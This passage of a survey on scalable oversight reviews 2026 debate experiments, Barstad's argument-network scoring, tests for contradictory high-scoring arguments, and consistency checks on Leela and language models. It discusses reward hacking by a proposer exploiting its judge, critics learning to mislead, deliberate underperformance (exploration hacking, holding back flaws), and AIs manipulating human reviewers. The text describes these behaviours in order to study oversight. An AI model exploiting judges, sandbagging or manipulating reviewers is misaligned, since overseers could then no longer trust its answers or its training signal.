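Three months later, Elasky, Goyal and colleagues reported better results on harder problems: 976 from programming contests and 120 from ARC-AGI-2, a more difficult set of grid puzzles. They also changed the debate format so that one model proposes a solution and a critic decides whether to agree with it before either makes a speech. The baseline was open consultancy, which had the same proposer but no critic.

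The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also read a sample of transcripts to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had done their own checking. Debate raised the macro-F1 score for three of the five model pairs.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score from debate | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
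|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points but remained significant.

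Elasky and colleagues conclude that for debate to help, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's points instead of just summarising them. The two unsuccessful pairs met neither condition. In the last two rows, the judge checked less when it had a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The successful pairs were also the most capable models overall, so general ability might explain part of the difference.

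Where debate worked, it did so mainly by reducing the judge's approvals of wrong solutions, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the coding tasks, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not have the same effect, so the gain didn't come simply from using more computation. Part of the improvement since February may come from better test material. In the post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers say they abandoned the original BigCodeBench because of wrong answer labels, and ARC-AGI because their models had nearly solved it.

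The successful judges rarely needed more than the critic's first speech, since removing all the rebuttals left 94–99% of their verdicts unchanged. In debate theory, the exchange matters because it leads from a large claim to a small one, but here the judge could read the whole solution and critique from the start. A commenter on the same post objected that the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", because the critic may agree and both sides can win. The researchers accepted that their version isn't adversarial. Their results are good evidence for asking a second model to check an answer, but weaker evidence about a critic that has to attack every answer, right or wrong.

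### Letting the debaters change their minds

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the competition from debate. They collected 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them correct. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker.

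In the debates, each model had to defend its original answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the two models looked for the crux, the premise or step that caused their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. The table below shows the judges' scores, averaged over both pairs of models, both judges and three sets of questions. The last row shows how often the stronger model in each pair was right before any discussion.

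| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger consultant's own first answer | 64.6% |

Debate did no better than picking one of the two answers at random. Disagreement resolution did better in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, pair and question set, but on average a judge would have done slightly better still by always copying the stronger consultant. However, a judge might not know which consultant was stronger.

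The judge contributed very little to this result. The two consultants nearly always agreed by the end, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The method is therefore about as reliable as the consultants' agreement. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants reason honestly, and they say that debate is similarly vulnerable to a fundamentally dishonest model. But debate is meant to deal with dishonest arguments, while the rules of disagreement resolution don't reward a consultant for exposing one. Disagreement resolution also lost its advantage with more capable judges, and debate did about three points better.

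### Training models to debate

All three 2026 projects prompted existing models to debate, whereas Irving and colleagues had proposed training models to win debates. The self-play study had trained debaters in 2024, using preferences between speeches. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026) used reinforcement learning, with a weaker model as the judge.

Alice, the proposer, solved competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, the critic, argued that her solutions were wrong. Both were the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different instructions. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It judged each exchange eight times. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. For comparison, the researchers also trained Alice with the same judge but no critic, and separately with the correct answers.

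| How Alice trained | Her best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers, a small gain of two percentage points. With the critic, Alice's accuracy also stayed near its peak. Without one, she learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and her accuracy fell after its peak while her reward kept rising. This stability matters because developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked if nobody knows the correct answers.

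The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, letting Alice reply to Bob helped, and her accuracy was nearly as high as with the normal judge and no reply. The May study found that rebuttals did not help when a judge labelled finished answers, but it did not test them in training or with a judge this weak.

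The gains depended on limiting the length of Bob's criticism, because in early runs without a limit he won almost every debate with long speeches. The researchers contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which the critic also learned to mislead the judge but the proposer's solutions still became more accurate. A debate can thus train a better problem-solver even while its verdicts get worse, but developers couldn't then reliably tell from the verdicts whether the training was working.

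In a separate experiment, the researchers used the correct answers to set Bob's reward, without showing them to him. He learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when he was rewarded for doing so himself, but he made slow progress when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. The researchers suspect that the judge was too stubborn or inconsistent for him to learn from. Improving the critic may therefore be of limited use unless the judge also improves.

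### Why the results differ

Debate has helped most when the judge lacked a fact that the debaters could supply. In experiments that hid a story from AI judges, the judges could do little better than guess on their own, and a quotation from the text could settle the question. According to Elasky and colleagues, the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too. Part of the early success therefore came from debaters finding evidence for the judge, rather than from helping it check reasoning it could see but couldn't follow.

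A gap in skill between judges and debaters is closer to the problem that debate is meant to solve, but its effects are less consistent. Carro and colleagues suggest that the gap may need to be neither too small nor too large for debate to help. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too similar to the debaters to learn much from them, and small models like Gemma may have been too weak to evaluate their arguments. Human judges did benefit, although Carro and colleagues presume that the gap was widest for them. They call this explanation tentative, and they didn't vary the gap deliberately.

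The judge's starting point also matters. A person who starts at 41% accuracy has far more room to improve than a model that starts at 93%, and supplying a missing fact may be easier than overturning a belief. Trials that report only final accuracy mix these cases. Carro and colleagues avoided this by asking judges for an answer before and after the debate.

Prompted debaters also don't try to win in the way the theory assumes. Developers have trained them to be truthful, so two models assigned opposite answers may drift towards the same position. Carro and colleagues had to add a rule to prevent this. Models trained to win debates learn to use whatever persuades the judge, which makes them both more useful and more dangerous. Results from prompted debaters, good or bad, may not hold for debaters trained to win.

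### Assumptions that remain untested

Of UK AISI's four assumptions, good human input has the most evidence, though still not much. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people judged short factual disputes between debaters that had not been trained to exploit them. The reinforcement-learning experiments used debaters trained to exploit their judges, but those judges were AI models. Carro and colleagues also point out that their results concern average cases, whereas a capable debater would look for the claims on which people are most easily misled.

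No experiment here tested exploration hacking. The August 2026 study came closest, by instructing Alice to give wrong answers. Reinforcement learning soon overrode the instruction, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as before. But a model that occasionally disobeys its prompt gets a reward for the right answer and learns from it, while an exploration-hacking model would make sure it never got that reward. As a possible check, UK AISI suggests continuing to train Bob against a fixed Alice. If her reward falls a lot, the original training missed a strong strategy.

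The same study gives some evidence about whether training stabilizes. The researchers played earlier versions of Alice against later versions of Bob, and vice versa. After about 40% of the training, newer versions no longer had a consistent advantage, and the players didn't seem to be cycling through the same strategies. Both players may have found their best strategies, or they may have been stuck on mediocre ones.

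These trials didn't test obfuscated arguments either, the problem that stopped the human debates of 2020. The debates lasted a few turns and the judges read every word, so no one had to follow a single path through an argument too large to read. Elasky and colleagues say that the theory of obfuscation doesn't directly apply to their protocol. The mathematics debates had long solutions, but the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. If Bob exposed a flaw in the reasoning, the judge might still have had to work out the answer independently. A direct test would need arguments with a flaw that the experimenters know about but neither debater can find. It could also measure how many honest arguments are stable enough for the newer protocols.

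None of these experiments has included continued training during use, which is the remaining assumption. In the August study, the developers trained Alice and then measured her performance on new problems of the same kind. UK AISI's agent would face new kinds of question after its release, when debates would score its answers and further training would correct it.

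## Scoring an argument one step at a time

Argument scoring assesses every step of an argument, so it doesn't rely on an opponent to find the weak point, as debate does. Tor Økland Barstad set out the fullest version in December 2022, in a LessWrong post on argument networks. The post's scoring function combines rules about how the AI must write the argument with predictions of whether particular people would accept each step.

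This proposal is untested, and Barstad used only toy examples. He listed many things a scoring function could take into account, but didn't write one. He agreed with a commenter who objected that the function was "doing a whole lot of work".

Barstad revisited the idea in a half-finished draft that he has since set aside, *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* It begins with a deliberately bad plan to ask a superintelligent AI for mathematical proofs and have mathematicians check them. The AI could use its text to manipulate the mathematicians, and a long proof might take more than a lifetime to read. Predicting the mathematicians' verdicts avoids showing them the text. Splitting the proof into steps makes the predictions easier to test, since a person can check one step in a single sitting, preferably in 3 to 30 minutes.

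### What a reviewer sees

Each node of an argument network contains either an assumption or one step of reasoning. A step consists of premises, a conclusion, and an explanation of why the conclusion follows. Two steps are linked when one uses the other's conclusion as a premise. Anyone who accepts every node has accepted the whole argument, as long as the links are sound.

A short proof that there is no largest prime shows how this could work. Let P be any prime number, and let Q be 1 × 2 × … × P, plus 1. If P is 5, for example, Q is 121.

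| Node | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every whole number greater than 1 is divisible by some prime | Assumption |
| 2 | No whole number from 2 to P divides Q | Definition of Q |
| 3 | Some prime divides Q | Node 1 and the definition of Q |
| 4 | Some prime is larger than P | Nodes 2 and 3 |
| 5 | There is no largest prime | Node 4, since P could be any prime |

When P is 5, dividing 121 by 2, 3, 4 or 5 leaves a remainder of 1. The prime that divides 121 is 11, which is larger than 5.

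A reviewer assessing node 4 might see this:

- **Terms:** P and Q are whole numbers greater than 1. A number "divides" Q if it leaves no remainder.
- **Assumptions:** No whole number from 2 to P divides Q. Some prime number divides Q.
- **Conclusion:** Some prime number is larger than P.
- **Explanation:** The prime that divides Q can't be any of the numbers from 2 to P, so it must be larger than P.
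- **Questions:** Does the conclusion follow? How sure are you? Does the explanation rely on anything that isn't listed? Could any of the terms mean more than one thing?

The reviewer doesn't need to know where Q came from or what the rest of the argument is about. But a careful reviewer would notice that the step relies on an unstated fact, that 1 isn't a prime, because 1 divides Q and isn't larger than P. Most mathematicians would take this for granted, but in an argument network the AI would have to add the definition of a prime to the list of terms.

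Real nodes could take much longer to review than this one. Barstad imagines that some would take 30 to 60 minutes, because reviewers would have to learn the terms and check that they hadn't missed anything. Before that, they would practise on test nodes of the same type. But people needn't review every step of a formal proof, because they could approve a rule of inference once and a computer could then apply it thousands of times.

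### Predicting the answers

In Barstad's plan, people would review few or none of the nodes. A prediction system would use information about a particular reviewer to estimate how that person would answer. It could also predict reviewers' answers under better conditions than usual. The draft suggests giving them one step at a time, reminding them of common mistakes, setting a minimum thinking time, and making sure they have high blood sugar.

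Reviewers would say how confident they are, as well as whether they agree. For example, they could say that when they feel this sure, they expect to be wrong no more than 1% of the time. They could also say which of two claims they are more confident in. The scoring function could then reject any step for which the predicted confidence is too low. Barstad also hopes that asking people how sure they are will make them think more carefully.

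The function could give more weight to reviewers who are hard to fool. The prediction systems would identify them by estimating how easily an AI could persuade each reviewer to accept contradictory claims. Reviewers who answer "I don't know" to everything would not get the extra weight.

Suppose the AI replaces node 4 with a common mistake: "No whole number from 2 to P divides Q, so Q is prime." This is wrong when P is 5, because Q is then 121, which is 11 × 11. Most reviewers who are hard to fool might still accept the step. But if 1% of them would reject it, compared with fewer than 0.1% for a typical step, the function could treat the difference as a warning.

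### Checking the form and the links

Some questions are about how the AI wrote a step. Reviewers might have to say whether one definition is more ambiguous than another, whether a node contains only one step, or whether a clever person could have written it. A scoring function could also use simple measurements, such as the length of the text or the number of nested clauses.

Strict rules might make people harder to fool. Barstad compares this to magicians, who know a huge number of tricks but rely on far fewer basic techniques. A magician who must use the audience's own ball and cup, work with one hand, and be filmed from several angles will find it much harder to deceive anyone.

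One such rule would be to allow only arguments that fit a template from a short list. Barstad gives an example based on a familiar piece of logic:

- [Thing] belongs to [category 1].
- Everything in [category 1] also belongs to [category 2].
- Therefore, [thing] belongs to [category 2].

The AI can fill in "Socrates", "human" and "mortal", but it can't change anything else. If any node breaks the rules, the whole network could get a score of zero. Barstad would prefer as few templates as possible. Each should leave the AI little freedom of expression, but none should be specific to one narrow topic.

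An argument can also be wrong even when every node is right. In the proof about primes, suppose node 3 defines Q as 1 × 2 × … × P and leaves out the "plus 1". Some prime still divides this Q, and node 2 is still true of the original Q, but node 4 would combine facts about two different numbers. Dishonest debaters used the same trick with the word "iceberg" in OpenAI's physics debates. In an argument network, the AI must mark where nodes use a term in the same sense, so a program could compare the two definitions and find the mismatch. Predicted reviewers could check the other links by judging whether an explanation supports the stated conclusion.

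### Scoring the whole network

The scoring function has to combine the ratings of individual nodes into one score, and Barstad suggests doing this with a simulation. The function first estimates the probability that each node is wrong. In each run, it randomly marks nodes as right or wrong according to these probabilities, then checks whether the nodes marked right are enough to support the conclusion. The network's score could be the share of runs in which the conclusion is supported.

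An argument scored one step at a time gets a higher score if it reaches the same conclusion in several ways. Suppose each step has a 99% chance of being right. A single chain of ten necessary steps then supports its conclusion about 90% of the time. With a second, independent chain of ten steps, at least one chain holds about 99.1% of the time.

But the chains may not be independent. If one step in the second chain repeats a step from the first in different words, the two steps are either both right or both wrong, and the figure falls to about 98.3%. The second chain adds less the more steps it shares with the first. The function therefore has to estimate which nodes are likely to fail together, and Barstad says only that it would use "various methods and heuristics". Prover-estimator debate has a similar difficulty when ten papers all rely on the same faulty dataset.

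This kind of score, unlike the protocol of Li and colleagues, doesn't automatically reject an argument that depends on every step being right. A chain of 30 necessary steps scores about 97% if each step has a 99.9% chance of being right. The score would suit mathematical proofs, but only if the reviewers' confidence is accurate to a fraction of a percentage point.

### How the proposal differs from debate

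Argument networks and debate both break a large claim into small ones. They differ in how they use the pieces.

| | Debate as proposed in 2018 | Argument network |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the argument the AI writes down | A single path through it | Every step |
| What an assessor knows | The question and the exchange so far | One step, preferably without the topic |
| Role of competition | Central, since one side wins when the other loses | Useful but secondary |
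| What researchers measure | Which side the judge prefers | Predicted agreement with each step, and whether contradictory conclusions can both score highly |

Like doubly-efficient debate, argument networks require the whole argument to be written down, which takes a lot of computing power but not human time. An argument with a trillion small claims needs a trillion nodes, and the scoring function needs predictions for all of them.

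Hiding the topic helps because people often judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and a reviewer who sees only node 4 can't do this. But unlike debate, this method has no judge who gives an opinion on the original question, so the result depends entirely on the steps and their links.

Isolated nodes also make it hard to weigh evidence. Barstad wants each step to be solid, and would rather avoid nodes that weigh considerations against each other. The conclusion can be "maybe x", but the argument has to show rigorously how the AI arrived at "maybe". A case for buying a particular car would be hard to write this way because it involves many small pros and cons.

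Barstad thinks debate is simpler than argument networks, may need less computing power, and may work better for AIs near the human level. He suspects that argument networks, if they work at all, could handle more complex arguments and protect better against trickery. He isn't confident that he fully understands debate.

Argument networks probably would not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. If exactly one of 1,000 necessary steps is false and nobody can tell which, a well-calibrated reviewer would give each step a 99.9% chance of being right. A simulation that treats the steps as independent then gives the conclusion about a 37% chance, and an honest argument whose steps are equally hard to judge gets the same score. Rejecting both is safe, but Barnes's objection to prover-estimator debate applies here too. If reviewers are overconfident and give each step 99.99%, both arguments score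 about 90%.

### Ideas that don't split into small steps

Barstad wrote his post as a conversation with an imaginary friend, who raises most of the objections. One objection is that some reasoning may not break into pieces that people can understand. A child who keeps asking "why?" about bedtime soon reaches questions about the Earth's rotation, and a precise answer to any of them would branch in many directions. A single short statement can depend on dozens of unfamiliar concepts. People also have little short-term memory and can't picture shapes in many dimensions, so a step might be too hard for anyone even when the AI has made it as small as possible.

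Barstad largely accepts this, and says he can't guarantee that the method is feasible. His main reply is that there are usually many ways to show that something is true. The Pythagorean theorem, for example, has hundreds of known proofs. The scoring rewards an AI for finding a version in which people can follow every step, even if it found the answer in some other way. The draft uses the same point to distinguish the proposal from factored cognition, the idea of solving a hard problem by dividing the thinking into small tasks. In Barstad's proposal, the AI can solve the problem by any method, and only the checking has to be divided.

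The AI could also argue indirectly by writing a program that proves theorems, arguing that the program is reliable, and then running it on the Pythagorean theorem. People would have to understand why the program can be trusted, but not follow the proof. Barstad suspects that many argument networks would use this method. To argue that a 50,000-line program never deletes a customer's file, the AI could write a second program to check the first. The second program might be much shorter and easier to explain.

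He also thinks that argument networks don't need to be efficient. Reviewing every node that explains a piece of code might take far longer than writing the code by hand, but prediction systems would do most of the reviewing. The reviewers who matter can be more capable than the average person, or even the average Harvard student. It may also be enough if only a small fraction of arguments can be converted into a network.

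These replies are most convincing for mathematics and software, where terms are precise and a computer can do much of the work. They are weaker for the kind of question Barnes and Christiano had in mind, where even an expert can't write out the reasons step by step. The AI can search for a different argument, but a usable one may not exist. When the imaginary friend says nobody should rely on the strategy working, Barstad agrees and suggests exploring it alongside other approaches.

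### Predicting reactions to text nobody has read

The proposal depends on systems that accurately predict human judgment. They don't have to predict every answer, but they mustn't be overconfident or biased. Barstad is "somewhat optimistic" that such systems will exist in time. He points out that their accuracy can be tested, since asking a person a question is a kind of experiment.

However, some of these tests could take a lot of human time. Researchers would need several hundred hard-to-fool reviewers to tell whether 1% of such reviewers reject a step, rather than 0.1%. With 100 reviewers and a true rate of 1%, there is about a 37% chance that none objects. With 300, that chance falls to about 5%, but if each review takes half an hour, testing a single step takes 150 hours. Spreading the reviewers over many steps instead would show whether the predictions are right on average, but not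 whether they are right about the one step where an AI has hidden a mistake.

There is a more basic difficulty. The purpose of predicting reviews is to avoid showing people text from an AI that might manipulate them, but then nobody can compare the predictions about that text with real answers. A system could be accurate on everything that researchers are willing to test and wrong about the rest. Barstad has several suggestions:

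- Test the predictions on arguments written by people, and then on AI-written nodes that seem harmless, such as pure mathematics.
- Keep the reviewers away from the internet and from the people who operate the AI, so that a manipulated reviewer can't do much damage.
- Build several prediction systems with different designs, and trust a prediction only when they all agree.
- Have AIs bet against each other on what people will answer, so that each has a reason to expose the other's bad predictions.

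The imaginary friend objects that the AIs might guess which bets nobody will ever check. Barstad concedes this and proposes rewarding short programs. Suppose two AIs compete to write a program that calculates the area of a square, and the tests only use sides between 3.2 and 4.77. If one AI tries to make its program give an area of 43 instead of 100 for a side of 10, it has to add an exception to still pass the tests. The exception makes its program longer than its rival's, which lowers its score.

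This works for squares because the simplest program that passes the tests is also right everywhere else. But people may respond to skilful manipulation in ways that don't show up with ordinary arguments, and a short program that fits their ordinary answers would then mispredict their responses to manipulation. Barstad acknowledges that rewarding short programs doesn't always work. As a partial check, he suggests giving the AIs a smaller range of testable cases than necessary and seeing whether their predictions change outside that range. Agreement between several systems is also weaker evidence if they all learned from the same harmless examples.

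### AIs that try equally hard every time

The other main prerequisite is that the AIs writing the arguments try to get the highest possible score on every request, regardless of the conclusion or the effect on later requests. Hubinger's market-making proposal similarly requires an adversary that cares only about its next move. In the draft, Barstad says such AIs would be trivial to obtain with unlimited ability to train them, but he doesn't know how hard it would be in practice with a deadline. Training might also converge on AIs that do fairly well without making a full effort each time. When the friend in the original post asks how to ensure that effort, Barstad leaves it "as an exercise to the reader".

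According to the draft, the method needs AI of roughly human ability that developers have managed to contain. Barstad didn't expect it to work well with the systems available when he wrote. More capable AIs might write better arguments and predict people more accurately, but they would also be better at hiding a lack of effort. An AI that can argue convincingly for both x and not-x might deliberately write a poor argument for one of them, which would make the scoring function look more reliable than it is.

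## Whether a claim and its negation can both score highly

Barstad, in *Tor Okland Barstad's Shortform*, a collection of short posts, treats wiggle room as a yes-or-no matter: either high-scoring arguments for contradictory conclusions are possible or they aren't. More exactly, a scoring function S with a pass mark t has wiggle room on a claim x if both of these hold:

- Some argument A for x has S(A) ≥ t.
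- Some argument B for not-x has S(B) ≥ t.

The definition covers every argument that anyone could write, not only those that people have seen. Let S*(x) be the highest score that any argument for x can get. Then S has wiggle room on x exactly when the lower of S*(x) and S*(not-x) is at least t. Suppose the best possible arguments about four claims get these scores out of 100:

| Claim | Best score for the claim | Best score for its negation |
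|---|---|---|
| A sorting program always puts its list in order | 99 | 12 |
| The 50,000-line program never deletes a customer's file | 93 | 71 |
| A drug shortens a common illness | 88 | 84 |
| A tax cut would raise employment | 74 | 76 |

With a pass mark of 70, every claim except the one about sorting can pass along with its negation. At 80, this is true only of the claim about the drug, and at 90 it is true of none. Raising the mark to 95 removes no contradictions, but neither the claim about the file program nor its negation can pass any longer.

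Whether wiggle room is a fault depends on what a high score is meant to show. A commenter on Barstad's post disagreed that good arguments should support only consistent conclusions, since people often need to hear a good argument for something and then a good argument against it. Barstad replied that an argument can convince people either by moving them somewhat or by firmly demonstrating that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Two opposing lawyers can each make a moving case, but at most one can have a sound demonstration. He accepted that looking for contradictions limits his method to a subset of good arguments.

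### Searching for a contradictory pair

Researchers test a scoring function by asking AIs to write the highest-scoring argument they can for a claim, and then for its negation. This is similar to consultancy, where an adviser may argue either side. If both arguments score highly, the function has given a high score to an argument for a false claim.

If only one passes, the AIs have failed to find a contradictory pair, but one may still exist. How reassuring this is depends on how good they are at searching. Suppose that before the test there is an even chance that the function has wiggle room on the claim:

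| Chance that the AIs would find a pair if one exists | Chance of wiggle room after they find none |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 99% | 1% |

The top row includes both an AI that is too weak to find a pair and one that could find a pair but holds back. The results look the same in both cases, but more computing power would help only the weak AI.

Researchers could estimate how well the AIs search for flaws by planting some in copies of the scoring function. For example, one copy might accept any step that contains a certain phrase. If the AIs exploit 19 of 20 planted flaws, they can at least find flaws of that kind. But researchers can plant only flaws they have thought of, and an AI that conceals real flaws could still exploit the planted ones.

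A contradiction can also involve more than two arguments. Suppose a function gives high scores to arguments for each of these claims:

- The file program deletes files only when a certain setting is on.
- The setting is never on.
- The program has deleted a file.

Three claims can contradict each other as a set even if any two of them can be true together. A test that only compares claims with their negations would miss this. Barstad proposes a contest that would catch it. One AI writes an argument network, then a rival writes another and merges the two wherever they contain identical nodes. The rival succeeds if the merged network contains high-scoring nodes with contradictory conclusions, at least one of them from the original network. Other AIs can then attack the rival's network in the same way.

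### Contradictions in a superhuman chess program

Nobody has run this test on an argument-scoring function, but researchers have looked for contradictions in other systems whose answers people can't check. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) starts from rules that connect the right answers to different questions. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. Similarly, the probabilities it gives to a claim and its negation must add up to 100%.

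Fluri and colleagues mainly tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than people. Leela rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). They altered positions in ways that should leave the rating the same, apart from small differences as the end of the game gets closer.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating moved by more than 0.1 | Rating moved by more than 0.5 |
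|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Play the move that Leela recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap White's and Black's pieces | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move. After Black played that move, Leela's estimate fell to 0%.

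Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. But Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many failures when they replaced random sampling of pawnless boards with a program that gradually altered the boards to produce contradictory ratings. In one of the program's runs, the rating moved by more than 1, which had not happened with random sampling against the same version of Leela. A low failure rate on random examples is therefore weak evidence about what a determined adversary would find.

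Leela still wins its games, so a system can be very useful even if it occasionally contradicts itself. Occasional failures are a bigger problem for a scoring function because AIs would be trying to get the highest score they can. If only one argument in 10,000 gets a high score it doesn't deserve, they have a reason to look for that one.

A scoring function is also harder to test than Leela. Leela gives one rating to each position, so a check needs only two ratings. The test for wiggle room has to cover every possible argument on both sides.

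Fluri and colleagues also found contradictions in language models. GPT-4 predicted that sporting records would get worse in some years, which a record can't do. When asked to make bail decisions, GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant bail to a suspect who had committed more crimes. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent. Fluri and colleagues suggest that such checks could one day help detect lying, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth.

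### What debate guarantees about contradictions

A search can only fail to find a contradiction, whereas the theorems about debate limit how often a wrong answer can win, whatever its defender says. In the October 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues, a wrong answer loses each run with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ, where ρ is the limit on fragility and d is the number of rounds. They don't discuss whether contradictory answers can both win, but their theorems imply a bound:

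1. Take a yes-or-no question. Run the debate m times with an Alice who answers yes, and m times with another Alice who answers no. Accept an answer only if it wins all its runs.
2. One of the two answers is wrong. It wins any given run with probability at most 1 − ρ⁻ᵈ, whatever happened in earlier runs, because Bob makes new random choices each time.
3. The wrong answer therefore wins all m runs with probability at most (1 − ρ⁻ᵈ)ᵐ. Accepting both answers means accepting the wrong one, so the chance of accepting both is no higher than this.

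With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the bound works out as follows.

| Runs for each answer | Highest possible chance of accepting both |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 85% |
| 100 | 21% |
| 295 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.04% |

A single run therefore gives almost no protection against both answers winning. An honest Alice with a sturdy argument for the right answer is certain to win, and the wrong answer may win 63 times in 64. After a few hundred runs, both are very unlikely to remain unbeaten. This follows from soundness alone. Completeness adds that the right answer remains unbeaten, so the question still has an answer.

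The bound holds even if neither Alice tries hard, unlike the test for wiggle room. If the Alice who defends the right answer argues badly, she may lose, and the judge then accepts neither answer.

Bob has to follow the protocol, because if he always picked a subclaim that Alice had answered correctly, she could defend a false answer indefinitely. But when the rule is simple, such as a majority vote, an ordinary program could probably do Bob's job, so developers wouldn't have to trust a second AI.

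Doubly-efficient debate gives a similar bound if the judge takes a majority vote over repeated runs. Prover-estimator debate gives no such bound for an individual question, because its soundness holds only on average. In the 2018 game, opposite answers can't both win the same debate only because the rules require a single winner, which would be true even if the judge chose at random.

### Questions that neither side can win

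Suppose the question is whether most of 99 papers support a statistical assumption, and exactly 50 do. The right answer is yes, but an honest Alice exceeds the limit of 4 and loses every run. An Alice who answers no has to lie about some of the papers, and repeated runs will almost certainly catch her. The judge accepts neither answer, so the protocol avoids a contradiction but can't settle the question.

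The Alice with the right answer might try to defend it by claiming that 66 papers support the assumption. This brings her within the limit, but 16 of the 66 claims are false. Bob picks a false one with probability 16/66, and in each of the two remaining rounds she is left defending a false claim with probability at least 1/4. She therefore loses at least one run in 66 on average and has at most about a 1% chance of winning 295 in a row, so a true conclusion with false support does about as badly as a false conclusion.

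### When people answer a question and its negation the same way

The bound applies to two answers to the same question. It doesn't apply if someone asks the opposite question in different words, because people may not answer the two questions in opposite ways. Li and colleagues' definition of the judgment oracle doesn't require it to give opposite answers to a question and its negation.

Suppose one debate is about whether the literature justifies the assumption, and the judge's final question about each paper is "Is this paper sound enough to rely on?" People say yes for 66 of the 99 papers. A second debate is about whether the literature fails to justify the assumption, and the final question about each paper is "Does this paper have a flaw serious enough to set it aside?" People again say yes for 66 papers, so they have given incompatible answers about at least 33. In each debate, an honest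 Alice can report a two-thirds majority, which is within the limit, and she wins both debates however often the judge repeats them.

This is an inference from the definitions, not a result that Li and colleagues state. It doesn't contradict their theorems, which take the oracle's answers as correct. In this example those answers are inconsistent, and honest debaters report them as they are.

Developers could remove the contradiction by requiring both debates to use the same wording, but the choice of wording would then decide the result. They could also ask people the final question in both wordings and discard any paper for which the answers conflict. This would show them where human judgment is unreliable, but if they had to discard a third of the papers, many questions would go unanswered.

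### A judge who is consistently wrong

In an exchange with Barstad, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth raised the more basic objection that a scoring function that never rewards contradictory conclusions may still reward false ones. He also saw no built-in way to check whether the human reviewers were answering correctly or were right about their own ability to answer.

Barstad accepts that low wiggle room is necessary but not sufficient for a scoring function to reliably pick out good human judgments. In the simplest counterexample, a function gives high scores to arguments whose conclusions its designer likes and low scores to the rest. A function could also be intelligent enough to form its own view of each question and score arguments accordingly. Barstad proposes restricting how AIs may build scoring functions and hopes that good human judgment will then be the easiest way left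 to avoid contradictions.

A scoring function that never gives high scores to both a claim and its negation can still favour wrong answers. With ten unrelated yes-or-no questions, there are 1,024 ways to favour one side of each, and only one of them is right about all ten.

In the prime-counting game, Alice's false total of 19 fails because the judge finds that 51 isn't prime. If the judge instead firmly believes that 51 is prime, Alice wins with 19. If she honestly claims 18, Bob can steer the debate to 51, and she loses. However often they repeat the debate, the judge accepts the false total and never accepts both.

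Replacing the judge with a model that predicts human answers doesn't help, because an accurate model would predict the same mistake. Burns, Ye and colleagues similarly point out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions.

Barstad replies that claims are connected, so a false one usually has consequences that people can recognise as false. A judge who believes that 51 is prime can still multiply 3 by 17. An AI-written argument containing that multiplication would probably get a high score, and so would an argument for the judge's original belief, so the test for wiggle room would expose the mistake. But this only works if there is an argument whose steps people judge correctly. A false belief about the long-term effects of a new drug might not conflict with anything people already know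 or can easily check.

### Searching a model for consistent answers

An earlier line of research tried to find the truth by looking for consistency inside a language model. Burns and colleagues wanted to find out what a model knows even when it writes something false. They worked with its activations, the numbers that a model computes as it reads a text. Their method is called contrast-consistent search, or CCS:

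1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write one text that answers yes and another that answers no.
2. Record the model's activations for both texts. From each, subtract the average for all texts with the same answer. This removes much of the difference between the words "yes" and "no" themselves.
3. Train a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into the probability that a text is true. Call its results p⁺ for the "yes" text and p⁻ for the "no" text.
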